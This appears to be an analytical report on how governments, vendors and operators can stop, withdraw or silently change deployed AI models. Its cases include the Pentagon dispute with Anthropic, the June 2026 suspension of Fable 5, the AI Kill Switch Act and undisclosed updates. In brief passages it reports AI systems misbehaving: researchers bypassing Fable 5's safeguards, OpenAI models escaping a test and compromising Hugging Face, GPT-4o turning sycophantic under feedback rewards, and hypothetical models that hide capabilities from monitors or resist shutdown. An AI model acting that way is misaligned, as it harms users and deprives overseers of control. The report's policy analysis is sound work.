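The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

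On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the second law, which dates from 2018. This law covers a risk from "any person" and includes the word "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took that word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the ruling exposes other vendors that put limits in their contracts.

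Writing for the majority, Katsas answered the kill-switch point by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude when it trains each new version. The majority held that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" required subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". According to Bot Mutiny, she also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

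The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Neither depends on Anthropic being able to access a running system. They differ mainly on whether the law treats a vendor's open influence on the next model as a security threat.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) records that the government's appeal in the California case was also pending in October. At the start of December, the designation under the 2018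 law therefore remained in force, while the other designation had no effect.

### What a private operator can buy

The table compares the Pentagon's arrangement with an ordinary API and with open weights (model weights that a developer publishes for others to download and run).

| Question | Claude in Pentagon networks | Ordinary API | Open weights run in-house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can shut down the running model? | The Pentagon and its hosts | The vendor; the operator can only stop using it | The operator |
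| Who can replace the model? | The Pentagon and its hosts, with a version from Anthropic | The vendor, within its promises about snapshots | The operator |
| Who can monitor prompts? | The Pentagon, but not Anthropic | The vendor and the operator | The operator |
| What does the developer still decide? | How to train the next version and whether to sell it | The same, plus when to retire the current one | How to train the next version and whether to publish it |

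Control like the Pentagon's slows updates, including useful ones. When OpenAI fixed image handling in GPT-6 Sol in September, its API customers got the fix automatically. A bank with the Pentagon's arrangement would have had to wait for a corrected version and test it, and its model would have kept misreading receipts in the meantime. But the bank's tests might have caught the fault before the model went into use.

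The customer also loses the vendor's monitoring. If criminals found a phrase that tricked the refund agent into paying them, a vendor that watched many customers' traffic might notice the pattern first. A bank that runs its model in isolation has to detect the attack itself.

Dedicated capacity, the easiest upgrade to buy, is computing power that the vendor or a cloud company reserves for one customer. It helps with speed and reliability, but the machines and the weights normally stay with the seller, who can still switch them off or change the software. A bank that wants the right to approve updates has to negotiate it separately.

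A few companies will install a closed model on the customer's own premises. Google has offered Gemini this way since 2025, including on machines with no internet connection. This is the closest private equivalent to the Pentagon's arrangement, and the most likely buyers are large banks, hospitals and governments. A buyer should ask who approves updates and whether the software stops working when the licence expires, since the vendor could then shut off the model by letting the licence lapse. Few firms could expect Anthropic to make the arrangements it made for the Pentagon, which had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million and spent 18 months vetting the company for a security clearance.

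Almost any operator with competent engineers can use open weights. The bank can keep the same file for ten years, and an event like Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 would not delete its copy. But the strongest models usually don't have open weights, and the bank must secure and maintain everything itself.

The cost per refund depends heavily on volume. If the refund agent needs eight specialised chips at $3 an hour each, and the bank rents a second set for backup and testing, the bill is $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year, before staff. At 40 refunds a minute around the clock, that is two cents per refund. A smaller bank with 1,000 refunds a day would pay about $1.15 for each, and might reasonably stay with the API and work on a good fallback instead.

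## Stops ordered by governments or made by developers

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide. The US Commerce Department had barred all foreign nationals from the models under export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. No operator had chosen this stop, and it gave those that had already built on Fable 5 an unplanned test of their fallback.

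Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out, so most public information about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic.

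The order covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes the "deemed export" rule, under which giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The ban therefore extended to foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A vendor that had them could obey a similar order and keep serving everyone else.

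### What notice customers had

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m. (copied in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). At 9:26 p.m. Amazon's cloud division told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions (notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was running a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. The last reply arrived just before 9:58 p.m., and the next request failed at 9:59.

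A customer who saw the status page immediately therefore had 69 minutes to prepare, but the page described the suspension as having already happened. Customers who used Fable 5 through other companies' products depended on those companies for the news. GitHub (2026) updated its announcement of Fable 5 in Copilot, its coding assistant, with a note that access was suspended "effective today". According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, Vercel, which sells access to many models through one gateway, told users that it did not "know if or when" the model would return.

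Some operators would also have been unprepared for the way the model failed. Willison's script received error 404, the conventional code for something that does not exist, with a message that recommended Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Much software handles outages by waiting and retrying, and could have sent Fable 5 the same request for 18 days. The hypothetical bank with the refund agent would need a rule to switch to the fallback immediately when a model is missing.

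The bank would probably have had no claim against Anthropic for the interruption. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya observes in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that most agreements with AI providers contain broad terms allowing suspension for regulatory compliance. It advises firms to ask what would happen if a model disappeared at 48 hours' notice or less, although after June one hour is a better assumption.

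### What customers switched to

Anthropic's other models kept working, so Opus 4.8 was the easiest replacement. RAXXO Studios, a small studio, reports in *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it moved its automated work to Opus 4.8. Its account deserves some caution, because the studio also claims to have used Fable 5 for six days when the model had been out for only three.

The replacement did not suit everybody. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software project that had been progressing well with Fable 5 but "was stopped in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the work. A drop in accuracy is harder to notice than an error message. If the refund agent made mistakes in 1% of cases on Fable 5 and 3% on Opus 4.8, wrong refunds would rise from 24 to 72 an hour without any health check failing.

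A fallback from the same vendor can fail on the same evening as the model it replaces. Opus 4.8 began to return errors at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison lost Fable 5, and continued to do so for 12 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Anthropic did not give a cause. A rush of customers from Fable 5 may have caused the errors, but Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) also records 22 minutes of errors on 8 June, before anyone had to switch.

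Some customers may have left Anthropic altogether. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* promotes MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model, and reports that it had become the third most popular model among Kilo's users on the model marketplace OpenRouter. Kilo sells access to models through its own gateway. It does not report how many of these users came from Fable 5. Its argument for open weights is still sound, because several hosts can run the same model.

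The June withdrawal was a fairly easy test, because few companies can have moved important work to Fable 5 in three days and their previous models were still available. The British MP Alistair Carns, quoted in CXM (2026), wrote that British companies were testing the model and British hospitals were piloting it. Withdrawing a model that a hospital had relied on for a year would have been much more serious.

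On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the controls had been lifted. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. Anthropic promised customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft only that it would restore the model as quickly as possible.

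Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Users are notified when a request is blocked, and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed these changes a day before the model returned, but a company whose software switched back automatically on 1 July would have started using the changed model without testing it first.

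### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had caused a cyber incident while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917.

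In its draft of 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company that meets three conditions:

1. It operates a covered AI system, or a system that incorporates one.
2. It makes the technology available to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

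A covered AI system is one developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Anthropic and OpenAI would qualify, and Amazon might qualify as a host. The bank would not qualify unless its refund agent earned $500 million, which is unlikely.

Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from generating outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. News reports on the bill also list slowing a model down as a required ability, but the draft only requires the Secretary to consider that measure when writing the detailed rules. The other graduated measures the Secretary must consider include disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier model.

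The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of the following would count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- The system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
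- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

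These triggers fit the events of the summer rather badly. The Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 would probably not have met any of them, because people had bypassed the safeguards and the model had not hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. It is less clear whether the OpenAI case would have met one. The bill excludes incidents in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) "or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped. One could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because Hugging Face's systems were not part of the test. Congress should settle this in the text so that companies know whether an escape from a test counts.

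A company that broke the rules could be liable for up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. It would not be liable for a trivial breach or technical defect that it fixed within 30 days of discovery. Covered companies must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The draft bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown procedure, so a company could comply with one it had never used. After an order, the Secretary must verify that the company has complied, but an untested procedure may already have failed by then. The Secretary could perhaps require drills when writing the rules.

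The bill gives operators no right to demand a stop, even if they are the first to see the harm. The company must notify operators and users of an order "to the extent practicable" and explain how it might affect them, but only after the order is issued. This requirement does not cover ordinary changes to a model. The Secretary must consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, but does not have to require any continuity measures. Only the company under the order can appeal, so a hospital that lost access to its model could not.

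*AI kill switch bill* (2026) reports that Lieu urged Congress on 6 August to pass the bill this year. The bill was still in committee later that month, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

### OpenAI's 30-minute window

A developer can also stop a model or agent without waiting for a government. OpenAI published a shutdown process in September 2026. It includes the 30-minute limit that Axios reported, after which staff must pause an agent unless the alert has proved false. The company aims to make the shutdown automatic.

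Whether to remove the human check depends on how often the alerts are wrong. Suppose a vendor's monitor watches a million agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, while one run in ten million is truly dangerous. The monitor would raise ten false alarms a day and a real one about every ten days. An automatic shutdown would stop about 100 harmless agents for each dangerous one, to save up to 30 minutes.

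If each mistaken stop cost a customer $1,000, those 30 minutes would cost $100,000. A faulty refund agent would pay out $42,000 in that time, so checking before stopping it is worthwhile. An agent breaking into another company's network could easily do more than $100,000 of damage in half an hour, and should be stopped at once. If the vendor made false alarms ten times rarer, an automatic stop would be worthwhile even for refunds.

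OpenAI sets the threshold for stopping an agent, but its customer, the bank, bears the consequences of a mistaken stop. A bank with a good fallback can tolerate a vendor that stops agents readily.

The UK government rejected an amendment that would have required data centres to have stop equipment and hold regular drills. The drills would have filled the gap that H.R. 9917 leaves. However, stopping a single model at a data centre is awkward because the same building may handle hospital records and company payrolls, and the vendor may be able to route requests for the model to another site, perhaps in another country. To stop a widely used model, a government would have to stop it at every site that runs it.

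### Whether central stops are a good idea

The June withdrawal is good evidence that a central stop can take effect across several platforms. Amazon removed Fable 5 from its cloud in every region at Anthropic's request, and GitHub and Vercel also suspended it. If each customer had needed to act separately, some would probably still have been using the model weeks later.

The episode is weaker evidence that a developer can stop a model quickly. Anthropic controlled its own servers and had decided to comply, yet Fable 5 was still answering Willison's script more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. Anthropic presumably spent some of that time reading the order and working out whom it covered. A company that had rehearsed might have stopped the model within minutes. But a stop that takes 278 minutes would be of little use against an agent that can break into a network in ten minutes.

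A vendor can also see harms that no single operator would recognise. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests. At 40 requests a minute, the refund agent would do it about every 17 days, and the bank would probably dismiss it as an isolated mistake. A vendor handling a billion requests a day would see it a thousand times a day. To detect such faults, the vendor has to look at customers' data. According to GitHub, Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, but keeps none for the other Claude models in Copilot.

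Rep. Ted Lieu argues in his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* that AI systems now take actions, such as financial transactions, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down those that go rogue. Anthropic partly agrees. In its June statement, it supported letting the government block unsafe deployments, provided that the process was statutory, transparent and grounded in technical facts. On this point the bill, H.R. 9917, would improve on the June order, which Anthropic said gave no specific details of the security concern. The bill at least lists its triggers, provides for court review and requires a report to Congress.

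A central stop also affects people who have done nothing wrong. In June, the government was concerned about one way of misusing one model for cybersecurity, but Anthropic also had to cut off customers who used Fable 5 to draft letters. Mishcon de Reya calls dependence on a foreign technology company a single point of failure outside the control of British organisations or their government.

A government could also use its power to stop a model to punish a company it dislikes. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people suspected this in June because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. The security researcher Peter Girnus pointed out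 that the company had described its own product as a kind of weapon.

The public evidence does not show whether the government acted out of concern for safety. It lifted the controls after Anthropic had built a classifier against the reported technique, which is consistent with that concern. But Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and the government did not have those models withdrawn. Without seeing the order, outsiders cannot check whether the government had a better reason.

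H.R. 9917 would not remove this risk entirely, because its definition of a loss-of-control scenario has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, the definition could include the agent that kept deleting Summer Yue's email, if the model behind it was large enough. A court would probably find shutting down a whole model over one person's email disproportionate, but the model would stay off while the court considered the case.

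Central stops are also limited because an order to a vendor does not delete open weights that people have already downloaded, and a person who loses one hosted model can often use another with similar abilities. Girnus noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. This objection is strong when many models share the dangerous ability, as Anthropic's tests suggest was the case in June. It is much weaker when the fault belongs to one hosted model, such as one that has begun to resist shutdown, because turning off that model removes most of the danger if nobody has copied its weights.

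### What an operator's own halt authority adds

Most of an operator's problems are far too small for a government to act on. At $84,000 an hour in wrong refunds, the refund agent would take about 50 days to reach the $100 million economic damage threshold in H.R. 9917, but a clerk with halt authority could stop it within minutes.

The clerk can also stop only the refunds, whereas the June order took away the whole model. When someone else stops the model, the bank still has to bring its unfinished refunds to a safe state.

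The authority to halt a model is useful again when the model returns, because neither the government nor Anthropic would hold the model back for the bank to test it first. On 1 July the head of risk could have kept the refund agent on its fallback until staff had tested Fable 5 with the new classifier, perhaps on 500 old complaints with known answers.

The bank's software has to treat a withdrawal and a deliberate halt differently. An automatic switch to a second model keeps customers served if the vendor withdraws the first, but it would also restart refunds that the clerk had stopped because they were wrong. The second model's software should check the "refunds allowed" setting before every payment, as the first one's does. The bank can rehearse both cases in an afternoon. Engineers first block the first model's name and confirm that the second takes over. Then the clerk turns refunds off,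 and the engineers confirm that neither model can issue one.

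## Unannounced changes: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and later cases

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers' software received an error, but a model that has changed keeps responding, so the operator may have no sign of the change. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the update within days of its release because it was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users too readily.

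### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which can favour agreeable answers because people sometimes prefer them. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

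OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release, and so did its A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. But that kind of test relies partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and A/B test results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

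The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The halt time was therefore about five days, and OpenAI spent roughly three of them detecting the problem. If a similar change had made 2% of the hypothetical bank's refunds wrong, its agent would have paid out about $200,000 in error over five days.

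OpenAI told users little about the update at first. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model more proactive. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post OpenAI published during the rollback, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to tell users about even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models in future, along with their known limitations.

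OpenAI has not kept that promise consistently. On 6 June 2025 it announced in its release notes that it was withdrawing a version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The notes have no earlier entry for that version. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 thinks before answering in ChatGPT, and accidentally did the same to the "Extended" setting, which is meant for longer thinking. It disclosed both reductions in the release notes on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake.

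### Whether API customers got the update

OpenAI's accounts of the sycophantic update cover only ChatGPT. A business that used a dated API snapshot, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, was almost certainly unaffected.

It is unclear whether the April update reached `chatgpt-4o-latest`, an API alias for the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) states that the alias continued to point to the most recent ChatGPT model. But Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on launch day that developers could not yet use the new version through the API. OpenAI's notes support Neowin's report, because the entry for the previous update in March names the alias and the April entry does not. The alias probably did not yet point to the new version when OpenAI began the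 rollback, but a business using it that weekend could not confirm this from OpenAI's explanations.

If the alias did move, its users were worse off than ChatGPT users, because Sunday night's correction to ChatGPT's system prompt would not have reached them. OpenAI retired the alias in February 2026, after three months' notice.

### Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026

A vendor can also make a model worse without retraining it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The faults were in the software and settings that run Claude, and all three affected API customers.

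The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. At that rate, if the refund agent had used Sonnet 4 and made one request per refund, 384 of its 2,400 requests would have been misrouted. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so the errors would have been concentrated among some customers, who would have had a bad conversation from beginning to end.

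On 25 August Anthropic introduced a configuration error that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. It rolled the change back on 2 September.

An attempted repair caused the third fault. Parts of the serving software calculated word probabilities at different precisions, so they could rank different words as most likely, and the most likely word was sometimes dropped from the options. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it installed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug in a fast method for finding the most likely words. That method then sometimes returned completely wrong results. Because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, a customer who reran a failed test might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

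Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but at first there seemed to be no more complaints than usual. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page, that it had found the causes.

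Customers who reached Claude through another company's cloud were much less affected. The second and third faults did not affect those platforms, and misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock. This is a good reason for the bank to keep access to the same model through a second host. A second host would often help with faults in serving software, but not if the developer released worse weights to every host.

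Anthropic published a second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026. It covers three problems in the coding agent Claude Code, the office agent Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit customers use to build agents. The API was unaffected, so operators that had written their own agent software were not affected, but those that had built on the Agent SDK may have been.

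- On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long delays were making the program appear frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March it changed the software to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software do this at every later turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
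- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had explained the first change in a message inside Claude Code, but most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Notifying users of a change has little effect unless someone is responsible for acting on the notice.

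### Another model under the old name

On 29 January 2026 Together AI, a cloud company that hosts open-weight models, began using a newer model, `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512`, to answer requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3`. The newer model has about 14 billion weights and the older one about 7 billion.

Together AI's *Deprecations* allows such a redirect after three days' notice if the new model is an upgrade in the same lineage with strongly compatible behaviour. If the architecture or behaviour differs substantially, the company must leave the choice to the customer, because "a silent redirect would be misleading". Together AI classed this replacement as an upgrade, but Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* calls it "entirely different". Chauvin's description is more convincing, because the new model is twice the size and from a later generation, which makes it hard to regard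 as the old one with targeted improvements.

Together AI announced the redirect in its *Changelog* on the day it began, though customers may have received earlier notice by email. Less than four weeks later, on 25 February, the company also withdrew the replacement model. Because the original has open weights, customers could still run it on a dedicated machine rented from Together AI, or run it elsewhere.

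xAI retired eight models at noon Pacific time on 15 May 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, it notified customers on the evening of 5 May, less than ten days before. One customer complained that they had just spent time and money moving to Grok 4.1 Fast, which xAI had released only in November. Willison wondered whether xAI had been running the old models in a data centre that it had just leased to Anthropic. That could explain the short notice, but xAI did not confirm it.

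The notice that Willison quotes warned that requests to the old models "will no longer work". However, xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, last updated five days after the deadline, states that the old names still work but send requests to other models, mostly Grok 4.3. Requests to the old reasoning models go to Grok 4.3 at its low effort setting, and xAI charges the new model's prices.

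xAI presents the redirect as a convenience, since customers need not change their code. For the refund agent it would be worse than an error. An error would trigger the fallback, which the bank has tested, but a redirect would put an untested model in charge of refunds while the bank's logs still showed the old name.

Oracle, which sells access to Grok 4 through its own cloud, gave its customers three months before retirement. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* sets the retirement date as 15 August. The short deadline for xAI's own API was therefore xAI's choice rather than a requirement of the model.

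### What vendors promise in writing

| Company | Notice before it retires a model | Promise about a model's name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 months for specialised ones; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Snapshots keep behaviour consistent; aliases can move |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Weights and configuration stay fixed; routing, safety classifiers and sampling can change |
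| Google | Publishes the earliest possible shutdown date for each model (2025 documentation) | Two weeks' notice by email before a "latest" alias moves (2025 documentation) |
| Together AI | 2 or 3 weeks; under 24 hours for previews | Can redirect a name to an upgraded model after 3 days |

Google's promise about aliases is unusually useful because it gives an operator time to test a new version before the alias moves. But Google has also redirected a dated name. In May 2025 it announced on its developer blog that `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` now pointed to the 6 May version. The model was a preview, which customers should not expect to be stable, but many would have taken the date in its name as a guarantee that it would not change.

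Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* states openly that its experimental "Labs" models "allow silent updates at any time". An operator that reads this can tell that a Labs model is unsuitable for a refund agent.

OpenAI's notice periods have an exception for safety and compliance, but the company has also departed from them without citing either reason. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that it would shut down its remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, although nothing in the policy marks them as previews or specialised variants. A customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum about a shutdown "without required notice". The complaint looks justified, although three months is far more than xAI's customers got. People who use GPT-4o in ChatGPT got only 15 days, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13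 February.

Cloud companies can set their own retirement dates, so a bank that buys Claude through a host needs to check the host's policy too. Databricks' *Retired models policy* gives 30 or 90 days' notice, but only to customers who used the model in the 30 days before the announcement. A bank that keeps a second model only for emergencies, and has not sent it a request for six weeks, could lose that fallback on the day of the announcement. A small automatic test every week would prevent this and confirm that the fallback works.

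Retirement periods do not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from tightening a safety filter. Together AI's policy comes closest to limiting such changes. It treats a release as a new model if changes to the safety policy or system prompt noticeably affect the outputs, and Together AI cannot then redirect customers to that release automatically. But this rule covers replacement models and would not obviously apply to a filter added to an existing model.

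Change logs mostly record changes that have already happened. On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant a new style of answer in both ChatGPT and the API, and announced it in the release notes the same day. An operator could use such an entry to explain a strange result, but not to test the new version before it took effect.

### The case for changing without notice

Vendors have good reasons not to announce every change in advance. If criminals found a phrase that made AI refund agents pay them, announcing the fix a week early could alert others to the flaw while they could still exploit it.

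Small updates are also very frequent. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a monitoring experiment by Chauvin and colleagues, flagged 37 suspected changes at seven providers in a little over four months. When the researchers asked about them, the hosts Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. If providers emailed a bank about every small update, the bank would soon stop reading the emails.

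Vendors may also be unable to describe what has changed. OpenAI said in its August 2024 release notes that it would like to tell users exactly how a new version's responses differ, but that measuring and communicating this was still a research problem.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a disputed 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

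Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had mostly measured a change in which answer the model guessed. The June version's code had failed largely because it was wrapped in formatting marks that the test did not remove. Chen and colleagues had mistaken these changes in behaviour for lost ability. They later added numbers that were not prime and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which they attributed partly to the June version's weaker response to requests to reason step by step.

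The criticism was right about ability, but an operator also has to care about behaviour. If the refund agent's model began to write "$35.00" where the payments system expected "35", refunds would fail even if the model had become more capable. The two versions in the study were separate snapshots, so a customer who had pinned the March version would have avoided the change until OpenAI retired it.

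Chauvin gives the operators' reply that small changes are fine, but vendors should disclose them, including changes to infrastructure, so that customers can check their own uses. This largely answers the point about description. If a vendor says that it replaced its sampling code on 26 August, the bank can rerun its tests, and the vendor does not need to predict how the update will affect refunds.

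Instead of sending an email, the vendor could disclose changes by attaching a version number for the serving software to every response. The bank's program could then start a test whenever the number changed. OpenAI added such a field, `system_fingerprint`, to its API in 2023. These version numbers would also help vendors trace complaints to changes. When complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August 2025, Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to traffic routing.

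### Which changes a vendor can announce

Vendors can announce planned changes in advance, but they can usually explain urgent ones only as they make them or afterwards. They cannot announce faults they have not found.

| Change | Cause | What the vendor could have announced beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New weights | The update and its testers' doubts, but not the full extent of the sycophancy |
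| Claude, August 2025 | Serving software and routing | The software changes, but not the bugs |
| GPT-5.2 thinking time, January 2026 | Configuration | The intended reductions, but not the accidental one |
| Mistral model at Together AI, January 2026 | Redirection | Everything |
| Claude Code's default effort, March 2026 | Configuration | Everything |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Bug in the agent software | The intended deletion, but not the repeated one |
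| Claude Code's short answers, April 2026 | System prompt | The new instruction, but not its effect on quality |
| Eight xAI models, May 2026 | Retirement and redirection | Everything |

In most of these cases the vendor introduced a fault while making a planned change. With advance notice, the bank would have known when to look for a fault, though not that there was one. If OpenAI had given API customers a week to try the new GPT-4o before switching an alias to it, some would probably have noticed the flattery. OpenAI plans a similar step for ChatGPT, letting volunteers try some updates before release.

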